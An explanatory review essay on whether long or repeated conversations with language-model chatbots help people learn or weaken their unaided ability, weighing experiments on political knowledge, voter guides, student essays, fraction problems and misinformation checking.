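# Long Conversations with Language Models: What Users Learn, and Which Users Benefit

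## What counts as a long conversation, as learning and as dependence

A chatbot built on a large language model replies in ordinary language and takes earlier turns into account, so a user can ask a follow-up question, object to an answer or hand over a whole task. People use these systems for schoolwork, writing and finding out about politics and the news. ChatGPT has over 900 million weekly users. According to figures collected in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), college-age people send nearly half of ChatGPT's messages, and more than a quarter of those messages relate to learning.

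Researchers disagree about how such conversations affect users. Some think users learn from them, because a chatbot can keep explaining a point in different words for as long as the user asks. Others think repeated use weakens people's ability to do things on their own, because a chatbot will also give the answer to anyone who would rather not work it out. A third view is that the effect depends on the user, so a reflective or politically confident person gains from a conversation that has no effect on someone else.

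Part of the difficulty is that the same hour with a chatbot can be tutoring or delegation. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it, and let a randomly chosen group use AI. A research assistant read the ChatGPT logs and judged that 61 percent of users had worked with the chatbot (mainly by asking it to explain things), 9 percent had it do the work for them, and 27 percent did both. The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in essays 1.50 standard deviations better than those of students without AI (a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores in the comparison group). That advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote a second essay unaided (an estimated −0.14). The students who had asked for explanations wrote first essays that were only 0.09 better, but they did 0.34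 better on an unaided test and were still 0.24 ahead a week later.

These comparisons are rough, because nine percent of the users is a handful of students and the students chose how to use the tool. They still show that "35 minutes with ChatGPT" poorly describes any one student's experience.

### Three meanings of "long"

Conversation length is the number of turns that user and chatbot exchange in one session. This number is often small. The 397 political conversations in Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka's *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) averaged about five user turns each. By that standard, a conversation of ten messages would be long, though it might take less time than reading a newspaper article.

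Repeated use means several separate sessions over days or weeks. It can reveal changes that don't show up within a single session. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), participants described at the start, and again four weeks later, their experience of checking news stories with a chatbot. Fourteen of them, or 21 percent, drifted from relying on themselves towards accepting the chatbot's guidance. One participant felt at first that they were improving at the task, but by the fourth week had become "fairly passive in this process" while the chatbot did the checking.

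Habitual use is self-chosen use over months or years. Few people would let an experimenter decide how they study for three years, so research on habitual use is designed quite differently. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), for example, follows learners through years of practice in which they could delegate problems to AI, then measures how they perform in evaluations without it.

Evidence about a single chatbot session does not carry over to habitual use, or vice versa. If people do worse straight after a 15-minute session, the experiment cannot show whether the loss would be gone the next morning or grow with every session. Habitual users chose to use chatbots, so they may have differed from other people before they started, which makes it hard to identify the effect of use. Randomly assigning people to a session avoids this problem.

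Measures of "long" can differ in how they relate to dependence. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, with separate questions about time since first use, change in use, frequency of use and the length of a single session. People who called themselves dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, while the rest typically used them several times a week. The dependent group's use had also grown more. Session length and time since first use did not distinguish the groups, but the study counted only large differences, so it could have missed a modest link with session length. Milton and colleagues point out, though, that some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use, a rule that would miss someone who opens a chatbot thirty times a day for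 two minutes.

### What a test score measures

Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a person manages during a task with whatever support is available, from learning, which is a lasting change in what the person knows or can do. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (Yan, Greiff and colleagues, 2025) repeats the standard example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well and can't use any of the material a month later.

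With chatbots the gap can be wider, since the chatbot may be producing the performance. Yan and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that covered 69 experiments and put the benefit of ChatGPT and similar tools for academic performance at 0.7 standard deviations, a very large effect for education. But the blog post *The Wrong Test* (2026) notes that, by the meta-analysis's own count, nine of the 51 studies behind the performance estimate let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, 33 did not report whether they allowed it, and only nine clearly prohibited it. We therefore cannot tell how much of the 0.7 reflects the students' own performance.

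A hypothetical learner, Mira, illustrates the distinctions. She spends an hour discussing with a chatbot how proportional voting systems turn votes into seats.

| Measure | What Mira does | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge before | Takes a test without the chatbot | 4 |
| Assisted performance | Solves exercises with the chatbot open | 9 |
| Unassisted performance | Takes a comparable test on the same material straight afterwards, chatbot closed | 6 |
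| Retention | Takes another such test a week later, chatbot closed | 5 |
| Transfer | Works out seats under a voting system that the conversation never touched | 4 |
| Confidence | Rates her own understanding before and after | 3, then 8 |

Mira's knowledge gain (her score after the exchange minus her score before it) is 2 points, and her confidence change is 5. A week later, half of the knowledge gain remains. If she would have scored 4 on the unfamiliar voting system without the exchange, nothing transferred. A teacher who marked only the exercises would say she had improved by 5 points, from 4 to 9, and Mira would probably agree.

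Real learners sometimes learn more without feeling that they have, which is the reverse of Mira's case. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on the unaided test right after the session and 3.9 points higher a week later, although the later estimate is less certain. Yet they rated their own knowledge about the same as the other students rated theirs.

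That experiment also shows why measuring a chatbot's effect on learning requires a comparison group. Students without AI improved too, from 31 to 56 percent correct, because they had spent half an hour on the topic. The chatbot's contribution is the extra 7.2 points. In a study that only tested people before and after a chat, the whole rise would appear to come from the chatbot.

The categories overlap a little in practice. The second essay in Contractor and Reyes's study had the same topic as the first but a different question, so it mostly measured retention, with a small element of transfer. Few experiments test more distant transfer, the kind a voter or an employee would need most.

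### Offloading and dependence

Cognitive offloading means handing a mental task to an external tool instead of doing it oneself. The usual definition, from Risko and Gilbert's review *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), is broader and covers any physical action that reduces the mental demands of a task by changing what the person has to process. Tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture counts, and so does setting a reminder on a phone. *Consequences of cognitive offloading* reviews research finding that people rely more on their own memory when an external tool takes more effort or time to use. A chatbot takes one typed sentence to use, so one would expect people to offload a great deal to it.

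Dependence is reliance that shows as worse unassisted performance, growing delegation or a felt need for the tool, and researchers measure each of these differently. It is different from offloading. Someone who always uses a calculator for long division, but could still do it on paper, has lost only practice.

Researchers measure loss on withdrawal by taking the tool away. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this with fraction problems in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In their second experiment, one group solved eleven problems with a chatbot in a sidebar, lost it without warning and then faced three more problems alone. The group solved 71 percent of those three, against 77 percent in a group that never had the chatbot. The comparison with a separate group is crucial because almost anyone does worse when help disappears, so a fall from one's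 own assisted score proves very little. Liu and colleagues also recorded how often people skipped a problem, because someone who has stopped trying and someone who has forgotten the method can end up with the same score.

Delegation is hard to observe. Students, at least, underreport it. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 17 percent of those with AI access said they had used it for drafting, but logs showed that 29 percent had. Prompt counts don't measure delegation well either. Ru (2026), in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition*, describes two people who each call on AI ten times, one to polish sentences and the other to generate the core of an argument. Ru also separates carrying out a step from governing the work, which means setting the goal, deciding when to stop and making the final judgment. How much of the typing a person does doesn't determine whether they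 govern the work.

One response is to score the work process, as *Offloading Score* (2026) does for people using AI tools. Their scores rose under time pressure. Hurried users had the tool execute the task in 38.5 percent of their interactions, compared with 11.9 percent for users with more time, and they rejected its output less often. The score detected this shift more reliably than usage counts or questionnaires. Because a deadline can produce the same behaviour as dependence, the result also suggests some caution about inferring dependence from a single session. Delegation counts as evidence of dependence when it grows over repeated sessions.

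Researchers measure felt need with questionnaires. They typically ask whether people agree that "I rely too much on AI chatbots" or that they feel uneasy, anxious or upset when they cannot use one. Milton and colleagues gave several such scales to 290 young adults, 74 of whom had said they were dependent on chatbots. Even those 74 mostly disagreed with the items. Many of the scales come from research on addiction and emotional attachment, whereas the young adults had in mind things like using a chatbot for every question or no longer starting a project without it. Some also felt their skills were fading, but such self-reports do not measure ability.

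A student could delegate every essay to a chatbot, feel no need for it and still write worse without it. A finding about "dependence" therefore means little unless the reader knows how dependence was measured.

### Efficacy and reflectiveness

Two traits come up often in research on who benefits from political conversations with chatbots.

Political efficacy is a person's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it effectively. Survey researchers in the 1950s treated it as a single concept, but later work divided it into internal efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own political abilities, and external efficacy, which is their belief that politicians and institutions respond to what citizens want. GESIS, a German social-science institute, publishes a scale with two statements for each type, which people rate from 1 (do not agree at all) to 5 (completely agree).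 One of the internal statements is "I am good at understanding and assessing important political issues", and one of the external statements is "Politicians care about what ordinary people think". The European Social Survey (2023) measures external efficacy by asking how much say the political system gives people like the respondent.

The split between internal and external efficacy matters for anyone using efficacy to predict learning. Niemi, Craig and Mattei (1991), in *Measuring Internal Political Efficacy in the 1988 National Election Study*, found that their four internal items measure a single concept, distinct from external efficacy and from political trust. GESIS cites older work in which the two kinds of efficacy were moderately correlated in the United States and almost uncorrelated in Mexico. Someone who scores 4.5 on the internal items and 1.5 on the external ones feels quite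 able to follow politics but thinks politicians don't listen. Averaging the two scores to 3 would hide both facts.

Internal efficacy is the more plausible influence on what a person gets out of a conversation, and the self-report measure in Furniturewala and colleagues' study is close to it. People with more education and more interest in politics tend to believe more strongly in their own competence, but the scale doesn't test whether that belief is accurate.

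Reflective capacity is a person's tendency and ability to examine their own understanding. It has no agreed measure, and the three in use assess rather different things.

Need for cognition is the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, and a questionnaire measures it by asking people how much they like hard problems. Deol, using American election survey data from 2008, found that need for cognition predicts internal efficacy but not external efficacy. So if people with high internal efficacy learn more from a chatbot, the reason may be their confidence about politics or their enjoyment of thinking.

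The cognitive reflection test, which Shane Frederick published in 2005, has right and wrong answers. In its best-known item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and the test-taker has to work out the price of the ball. Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is five cents. People who check their first thought do better on the test, but so do people who are good with numbers or have seen the puzzle before.

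Researchers can also measure insight from the transcript, without an extra questionnaire. Furniturewala and colleagues did this by using text-analysis software to count words in the user's messages that tend to go with reflection, such as "realize", "understand" and "think". One problem is that "I don't understand" also contains one of these words. A more serious problem is that the words come from the conversation itself. A good explanation may have prompted them, in which case the count reflects how the conversation went at least as much as what the user was like beforehand.

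### How a trait changes the effect of length

A moderator is a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. The claim that longer conversations help only some users is a claim about moderation, and researchers usually test it with an equation of this form:

gain = a + b(length) + c(trait) + d(length × trait)

Gain is the increase in a user's knowledge, length is the number of turns, and trait could be political efficacy or a measure of reflectiveness. If the trait is scored in standard deviations from the average user, 0 is average, −1 is low and +1 is high. The slope of length is the change in gain that goes with one more turn, and it equals b + d × trait.

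Suppose a study estimates b at 0.20 and d at 0.15 (invented figures), measured in points on a knowledge test per extra turn. The slope is 0.20 − 0.15 = 0.05 for a low-trait user and 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 for a high-trait user. Ten extra turns are then associated with an additional gain of half a point for the low-trait user and three and a half points for the high-trait user. The average slope of 0.20 describes neither user well. If d were 0.30, the low-trait slope would be −0.10, and longer conversations would be associated with smaller gains for low-trait users.

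The case for moderation depends on d. A statistically significant slope among high-trait users and an insignificant one among low-trait users don't show that the groups differ, because the two slopes can still be nearly equal. The equation is also symmetrical, so the same d could mean that the trait changes the effect of length or that length changes the effect of the trait. And since people usually decide for themselves when to stop talking, a positive slope may be due more to which users keep going than to what they learn from the extra turns.

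A mediator is a variable through which an effect may pass. For example, fuller explanations could lead a user to think harder, which could raise their test score. To test whether thinking is a mediator, researchers estimate the link from explanation to thinking and the link from thinking to score, multiply the two estimates, and compare the product with the overall association between explanation and score.

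## The case that talking with a chatbot teaches people

The optimistic case starts with the reader's ability to ask questions. A voter who doesn't understand a sentence about rent control in an official leaflet has to look it up elsewhere or read on without understanding it. In a chat, the same voter can ask what the sentence means, ask for a simpler version, and then ask what the law would change for someone who rents a single-family home. Good human tutors teach in much this way, and structured tutoring programmes raise test scores by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, according to research that Contractor and Reyes cite. Chatbots are also much cheaper and easier to find than human tutors.

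A conversation can also address one person's particular mistake. Someone writing a fact-check for the general public has to guess what readers believe and why, whereas a chatbot user can type it in. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, 2,144 Americans each had a three-round conversation in which ChatGPT tried to correct a misconception they held about economic policy. Even these tailored corrections were less persuasive when participants had been told that the chatbot was politically biased.

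All this makes it plausible that people learn from talking with a chatbot. But a chatbot usually replaces a search engine or a document, so the harder test is whether people learn more from it than they would have from those.

### Chatbots against search engines

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) begins with a survey of 2,499 UK adults in the days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32 percent had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks, equivalent to about 13 percent of eligible voters. By comparison, 54 percent of respondents named television as a source of political information.

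The team then recruited 2,858 other people for randomised trials. In the main trial, 1,147 participants rated how much they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each participant then researched two of the four topics, either with a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or by searching the web, and rated the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics show how much answers drift when people rate the same statements twice without researching them.

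Both groups came to agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones. On the statistical model's scale, research moved people 0.26 in the accurate direction, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine changed that by only 0.02. The paper's title treats the two as equally effective, which slightly overstates the result. It is safer to say that the study detected no difference. The 95 percent interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could plausibly be worse by a third of the gain or better by half of it. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance that differences within ±0.05 were negligible. Their interval would have to fit inside that range to show equivalence, but it is more than twice as wide.

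The gains were also modest. None of the shifts labelled in the paper's plot reaches a fifth of a point on the seven-point agreement scale, and agreeing slightly more with a true statement is a lesser achievement than being able to explain it. But chatbot users took slightly less time, about 18 minutes for both topics compared with 20 for searchers.

A chatbot might tell users what they want to hear. In a further trial with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o either to support whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction detectably changed how accurate people's beliefs became.

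Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, ran two nationally representative survey experiments in the United States, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, Google or nothing, whereas the British trials had no group without help. ChatGPT users learned more than people without help and felt confident in what they had learned, but Google users did about as well on both counts. ChatGPT users did better than Google users on one outcome, how well they understood the material they had researched. One would expect explanations to matter most for understanding, but one favourable outcome among several is weak evidence.

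The finding that people learn about as much from a chatbot as from web search gives the optimistic view only limited support. It suggests that people who switch from Google to a chatbot don't lose much knowledge, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that conversation itself, with its follow-up questions and tailored explanations, teaches better than reading.

### A voter guide that answers questions

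Someone using a search engine has to find good sources as well as understand them. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher removed the need to search by giving both groups the same text. Their chatbot drew its answers from California's official voter guide for the November 2024 election, and the comparison group read the guide itself on screen. About four weeks before the election, the researchers randomly assigned 1,463 California voters to either the chatbot or the guide, and to one of three ballot measures, which covered the minimum wage, rent control and criminal penalties.

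Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with either the guide or BallotBot open, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. On basic questions, whose answers appear in the first page or two of the guide, the two groups did equally well. On in-depth questions, which required further reading, guide readers got 76 percent right and BallotBot users scored 13.7 percentage points higher. BallotBot users also answered the in-depth questions about seven seconds faster, and were less often highly certain of a wrong answer.

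All of these results measure how people performed with a chatbot's help. Roughly a third of the messages participants sent to BallotBot were pasted quiz questions, so at least part of the 13.7 points reflects BallotBot's ability to find a passage in a document.

About a week later, in a test of what they had learned, 1,169 of the voters answered three questions without access to either source. Both groups got about 66 percent right. The estimated difference was −0.3 points, with a margin of error of about 3 points, which rules out an advantage close to the original one.

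The chatbot's advantage over the guide disappeared, but this does not mean that nobody learned. Ash and colleagues had no group that used neither the chatbot nor the guide, so both groups may have learned a good deal, and about the same amount.

A chatbot could also help by getting people to look into things they would otherwise skip. During the first session, BallotBot users spent 20 seconds longer than guide readers exploring a question of their own choosing, an increase of 80 percent. They were also more likely to open material on a different ballot measure, by 4.8 percentage points on a base of 6.8 percent. But over the following week, about one voter in seven reopened their source, with no clear difference between the groups.

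Voters who went back to BallotBot scored 9.2 points higher on the later quiz than BallotBot users who did not. This is the experiment's strongest evidence that repeated use helps, but it is weak. The returning voters had chosen to return, and they were older and more often Democrats, so they may have been keener voters to begin with. Voters who reopened the guide showed no clear advantage on the quiz, but their written reasons for their vote scored about 0.8 points higher out of ten when graded by a language model. BallotBot's returning users showed a smaller and less certain advantage on that measure. Ash and colleagues raise the possibility that chatbots help voters answer questions about a policy without helping them argue for a decision. That would be an important limit if it held up in an experiment that randomised who went back.

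### Studying an unfamiliar subject

The best evidence that a chatbot can add to what people learn from ordinary sources comes from Contractor and Reyes's experiment, in which undergraduates studied a topic and wrote an essay with or without AI. The group without AI could use Google, Wikipedia, the college library and a short introductory reading. The other group could use ChatGPT as well as conventional sources. Both groups had 35 minutes and used nearly all of it, so the experiment compares how much students learned in a fixed time.

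In the October 2026 version of the paper, the 7.2-point advantage on the immediate test equals 0.28 standard deviations, and the 3.9-point advantage a week later equals 0.21. The first gap is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021), but the second is less certain (p = 0.068). If AI access had no effect, a gap at least as large as the second would appear about seven times in a hundred.

Cheating makes the immediate result harder to interpret. Students with AI access were more likely to break the rules of the first test, by 9.6 percentage points according to their own reports. Leaving out everyone who admitted a violation cuts the effect from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations, while leaving out those caught by proctors cuts it only to 0.24. Nobody broke the rules in the second session, so its estimate doesn't have this problem, though it is smaller and less certain.

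In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes reported a gain of 0.27 standard deviations on both tests and no clear improvement in the essays of students who had AI (0.17, p = 0.245). The October analysis puts those essays 0.34 standard deviations ahead (p = 0.024), so the earlier finding that AI left essay quality unchanged no longer holds. In July, a language model labelled 32 percent of AI users as having the chatbot do the work for them, while the research assistant put the figure at 9 percent for the October version. The main result holds in both versions, but with about a hundred students in each group, changes in the analysis can evidently alter the secondary findings substantially.

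The first essay is a poor guide to learning because students could submit text that ChatGPT had written. AI-detection software flagged 22 percentage points more of the text in the group with access. A week later, when everyone wrote unaided, that difference was gone. The essays of students who had used AI, or could have, were 0.24 standard deviations better (p = 0.083), about the same as the gain on the later test.

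Access may have helped by changing how students spent their time. Those with AI gave about 5 percentage points less of their time to writing and about 4 points more to reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes argue that a chatbot makes each minute of reading more productive when it acts as a tutor, but removes a reason to read or write at all when it acts as a ghostwriter. In their sample, explanations were the most common request, made by 56 percent of students with access, and the average effect was positive. They also collected six experiments that randomly steered learners towards particular ways of using the same AI tool, some through purpose-built tutoring prompts. In four of the six, steering learners away from simply taking answers raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. Because the steering was random, these results are more credible support for the explanation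 than comparisons among students who chose their own way of working.

It is unclear why these students beat a comparison group that used Google when the British participants did not. One possible reason is that the students could combine ChatGPT with other sources, whereas in the British trial the chatbot replaced the search engine. The students also spent half an hour on one subject, compared with about nine minutes on each political topic, and they had to write an essay, which gave them good reason to ask for explanations. No experiment has tested these possibilities separately.

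### Whether more turns meant more learning

None of these experiments can show whether longer conversations teach people more, because the researchers randomised which source people used and let participants choose the number of turns. Luettgau and colleagues timed the sessions, but their main analysis does not relate the gains to conversation length. Taylor and Richey compared ChatGPT with Google and with no help, but did not compare longer chats with shorter ones. BallotBot users each sent about nine messages of about 12 words. Ash and colleagues examined which voters sent more messages and found that no trait predicted it strongly, but they did not test whether the extra messages helped. Contractor and Reyes also counted prompts, but they compared students by what they used the chatbot for.

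A correlation between turns and scores would have been weak evidence that longer conversations teach people more, because someone who sends twenty messages may be unusually curious or just confused. Researchers could test this directly by having some people stop after three turns and others continue for twelve, then testing everyone a week later without the chatbot.

The experiments also provide little evidence about long use. Each exchange was short, and the two follow-up tests came only a week later. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the British study, lists short sessions as a limitation and long-term effects as a subject for future research.

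The student results may also not apply to ordinary life. In the laboratory, students who saved time on writing had little else to do with it, so they read more, but at home they could simply stop working. Contractor and Reyes say that their findings do not imply that widespread adoption of AI will raise learning overall.

### The retracted meta-analysis

A much larger estimate of how much chatbots teach came from a meta-analysis that was retracted in April 2026, Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan's *The effect of ChatGPT on students' learning performance, learning perception, and higher-order thinking* (*Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, May 2025). It pooled 51 studies and put the benefit for learning performance at 0.87 standard deviations. Other researchers cited the paper over 500 times, according to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), and it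 spread widely on social media.

The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026. Landymore, in *A Major Paper Claiming AI Is Good for Students Just Got Retracted*, quotes the retraction notice, which refers to discrepancies that "undermine the confidence the Editor can place in the validity of the analysis". The trade publication GovTech points out that the notice did not identify specific errors.

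The abstract of *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* describes many mistakes in extracting data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting, and faulty analysis. It calls for editorial action, including retraction, after two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan resolved nothing.

Journals publish striking positive results more readily than null ones, so an average of published studies tends to be too high. Another critique, *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT*, adjusts for this and finds no evidence for the benefits that Wang and Fan reported.

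Correcting the arithmetic would not have made the 0.87 reliable, because many of the underlying comparisons were unfair. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) examined the studies in Wang and Fan's pool and those in a separate review by Deng and colleagues, which covered 69 articles and pooled 62 of them to estimate an effect of 0.7 on academic performance. They checked whether the ChatGPT group and the comparison group had the same teaching methods, the same practice with the kind of task on the test and the same time to learn. Often the groups differed, or the original papers gave too little information to tell. For example, if one class revises essays with ChatGPT every week while another attends lectures, the extra practice at revising could fully explain why the first class then writes better essays.

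Lawson and colleagues also note that both pooled estimates, taken at face value, would make ChatGPT more effective than intelligent tutoring systems, which are built solely to teach. That alone should have prompted some suspicion of the estimates for a general-purpose chatbot.

The retraction removes the 0.87 and any argument that rests on it. It does not affect the randomised experiments on British politics, American crime rates and vaccines, California's ballot measures or undergraduate study, because those researchers collected their own data. Nor does it change the quality of the individual studies that Wang and Fan pooled. Contractor and Reyes's average across 14 other studies of AI and learning is 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from 0.08 to 0.29. That is less than a quarter of the retracted figure, and publication bias could have inflated it too. An effect of that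 size would still move a student from the middle of a class of a hundred past seven or eight classmates.

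## The case that repeated use weakens unaided ability

The argument that chatbots weaken people's unaided ability is about users who repeatedly ask for answers. Its proponents accept that these users tend to do better while they have the chatbot, but expect them to do worse afterwards than if they had never used it.

### The offloading cycle

Suppose Mira, the learner from the earlier example, has to work out how many seats each party wins, and pastes the exercise into a chatbot before trying it herself. The argument has five steps.

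| Step | Have experiments with chatbots tested it? |
|---|---|
| The answer arrives before Mira has made an effort | Yes. Many people ask for answers when they can get them |
| She misses the practice the exercise would have given her | Partly, through study time and chat logs |
| Her skill stalls, while a classmate who did the sums improves | Yes, but usually within minutes of the chatbot's removal |
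| The next exercise feels harder to do alone | Barely |
| She delegates more of it, and gets even less practice | Barely |

The idea that effort helps people learn long predates chatbots. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for things that slow people down while they study but help them remember later, such as producing an answer instead of reading one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a tool that finishes tasks in seconds may change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that unaided work starts to feel slow and each act of delegation makes the next more tempting. People who rarely work unaided may also never find out what they can do. One programmer in Milton and colleagues' survey, who now spent less time writing code and more reviewing it, felt pressure to move faster and wrote that "spending hours unaided on a problem has a low return on investment".

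The claim about repeated use depends heavily on the last two steps. Without them, Mira still misses some practice each time, but nothing makes the habit grow. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes the whole feedback loop, but it supports growing delegation with a conceptual review rather than a test. The loop could also run in reverse. Ru points out that someone who encounters a serious AI error may keep using AI just as much but check its sources and make the final judgment themselves.

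Research on older tools doesn't settle the matter either. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) cites three experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, with 172 participants each, in which offloading improved immediate performance but lowered scores on an unexpected memory test. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills. It also notes that parts of a famous 2011 finding, that people remember information less well when they expect to be able to look it up, have repeatedly failed to replicate.

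The difference between these results may depend on whether people hand over the skill they are supposed to be learning. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out which sum to do, but a chatbot can do that step too. But *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) describes an exception, an experiment in which people who practised writing cover letters with AI put in less effort, then wrote better letters unaided than people who had practised with web search or with feedback from human editors. Perhaps people can learn more from reading a good letter than from reading the answer to a fraction problem.

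### Ten minutes of help, then none

The most direct evidence of harm comes from Liu and colleagues' three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. Each experiment took about 15 minutes and followed the same design as the fraction experiment described earlier. A randomly chosen group practised with a chatbot, GPT-5, and lost access to it before the final three problems. Two experiments used fractions and the third used short reading-comprehension questions. In the fraction experiments, the chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a user could simply type "answer?". Participants' pay did not depend on getting the problems right.

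| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the chatbot solved fewer of the final problems in all three experiments, but the first experiment probably exaggerates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, and people with the chatbot could solve three by copying its answers. The rule therefore tended to remove weaker participants from the comparison group but keep them in the AI group. The second experiment screened everyone on a pretest before introducing the chatbot, and the gap was 6 percentage points (p = 0.019), down from 17 in the first.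 Each person had three test problems, so a 6-point gap means roughly one fewer correct answer for every six people who had used AI.

The evidence on giving up is weaker. AI users skipped more problems in every experiment, but in the second, the largest and best designed for fractions, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). The extra skipping was still about half the size of the fall in accuracy in each experiment, so some of the apparent loss of ability may be people declining to try.

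The AI users may have missed out on practice, as the offloading cycle predicts. The comparison group had just worked through a set of similar problems by themselves, while many of the AI users hadn't. This is easier to believe than that ten minutes with a chatbot made adults forget how to multiply fractions. Another explanation is that people resent losing a tool that was doing their work, and stop trying for a few minutes. In the second experiment the comparison group also lost a sidebar, but theirs held only three worked solutions they had already seen, so they had much less to resent. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, and say they don't know whether the loss would last for hours or days.

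How people used the chatbot seems to matter. At the end of the second experiment, 61 percent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent had asked for hints or clarification, and 12 percent hadn't used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems and skipped 13 percent. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent and skipped 5 percent, about the same as the group that never had AI.

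The gap in results between people who wanted hints and people who wanted answers doesn't establish that hints are safe and answers aren't, because earlier differences in skill or motivation could account for part of it. For example, the people who ignored the chatbot solved 89 percent of the problems, 12 points more than the comparison group, even though both had worked without AI. Ignoring a chatbot is unlikely to have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated from the start. That difference didn't show up on the pretest, which had three easy problems on which all the groups did about equally well.

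*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 704 British adults worked on the same kind of problem. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only when someone explicitly asked for one. Participants knew in advance that they would be tested without it. The group with this assistant and no further intervention got 77 percent of the practice problems right, against 68 percent for a group without AI. On the unaided test, the assistant group scored 62 percent and the group without AI scored 65 percent.

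Given the spread of scores, the margin of error on that three-point gap is about eight points. The result is compatible with anything from no loss to a loss as large as the one in Liu and colleagues' second experiment. But only 39 percent of the people with the plain assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, so there was little delegation to cause a loss, if delegation is the cause.

Maier and colleagues also randomly assigned some participants to receive feedback after each problem on how they had been using the assistant. These participants asked for fewer answers and did better on the test than those who received no feedback. This is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues' comparison of hints and answers, although the feedback may have helped by making people concentrate as well as by leading them to delegate less.

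Studies have found similar losses outside arithmetic lessons for adults. High-school pupils in a Turkish mathematics trial did worse on an exam after practising with unrestricted GPT-4. Among 52 developers learning an unfamiliar programming library, those with AI did worse on a later quiz, especially if they had it write the code. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, which reports that result, also describes a study of 21 people that found no major difference in how well they understood the code. The programming studies are too small to show much more than that the effect is plausible.

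### Four weeks of checking the news

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use by testing the same people in three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot for up to nine rounds per item and judged them again. The chatbot, built on GPT-4o, searched the web for evidence and tried to talk people out of wrong answers. Finally, participants judged four new items on their own.

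When people started with the wrong answer, they switched in 81 percent of conversations with the chatbot, and accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. But unassisted accuracy after the dialogue was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

The paper describes that as a decline in people's ability to detect misinformation, but the unaided judgments participants made at the start of every session are a better test of a lasting loss. Participants scored 6.8 points lower on these at the last session than at the first, with a 95 percent interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. In week 2 they had scored slightly higher than in week 0. There is therefore no clear evidence that people lost a skill between sessions, although the interval is wide enough to include a serious loss.

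After two long sessions of watching a chatbot check headlines and inspect pictures, people also showed no sign of having improved at these tasks themselves. This may be the more secure of the two findings.

The only clear decline was in people's judgment of fake items in the minutes after a dialogue. A growing tendency to call everything real can't fully explain this, because it should also have raised accuracy on real items, which stayed about the same. People may have stopped looking for faults themselves once they got used to the chatbot finding them. Or something like boredom may have increased from one session to the next, which is quite likely for paid participants doing the same task for the third time. Tiredness from the 40-minute session itself wouldn't explain the decline, because it should have affected week 0 as well.

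Rani and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no comparison group judging the same items in the same weeks without a chatbot. Such a group could have separated these explanations. Its absence is the result's most serious limitation, because a fall from week 0 to week 4 does not by itself show what caused it.

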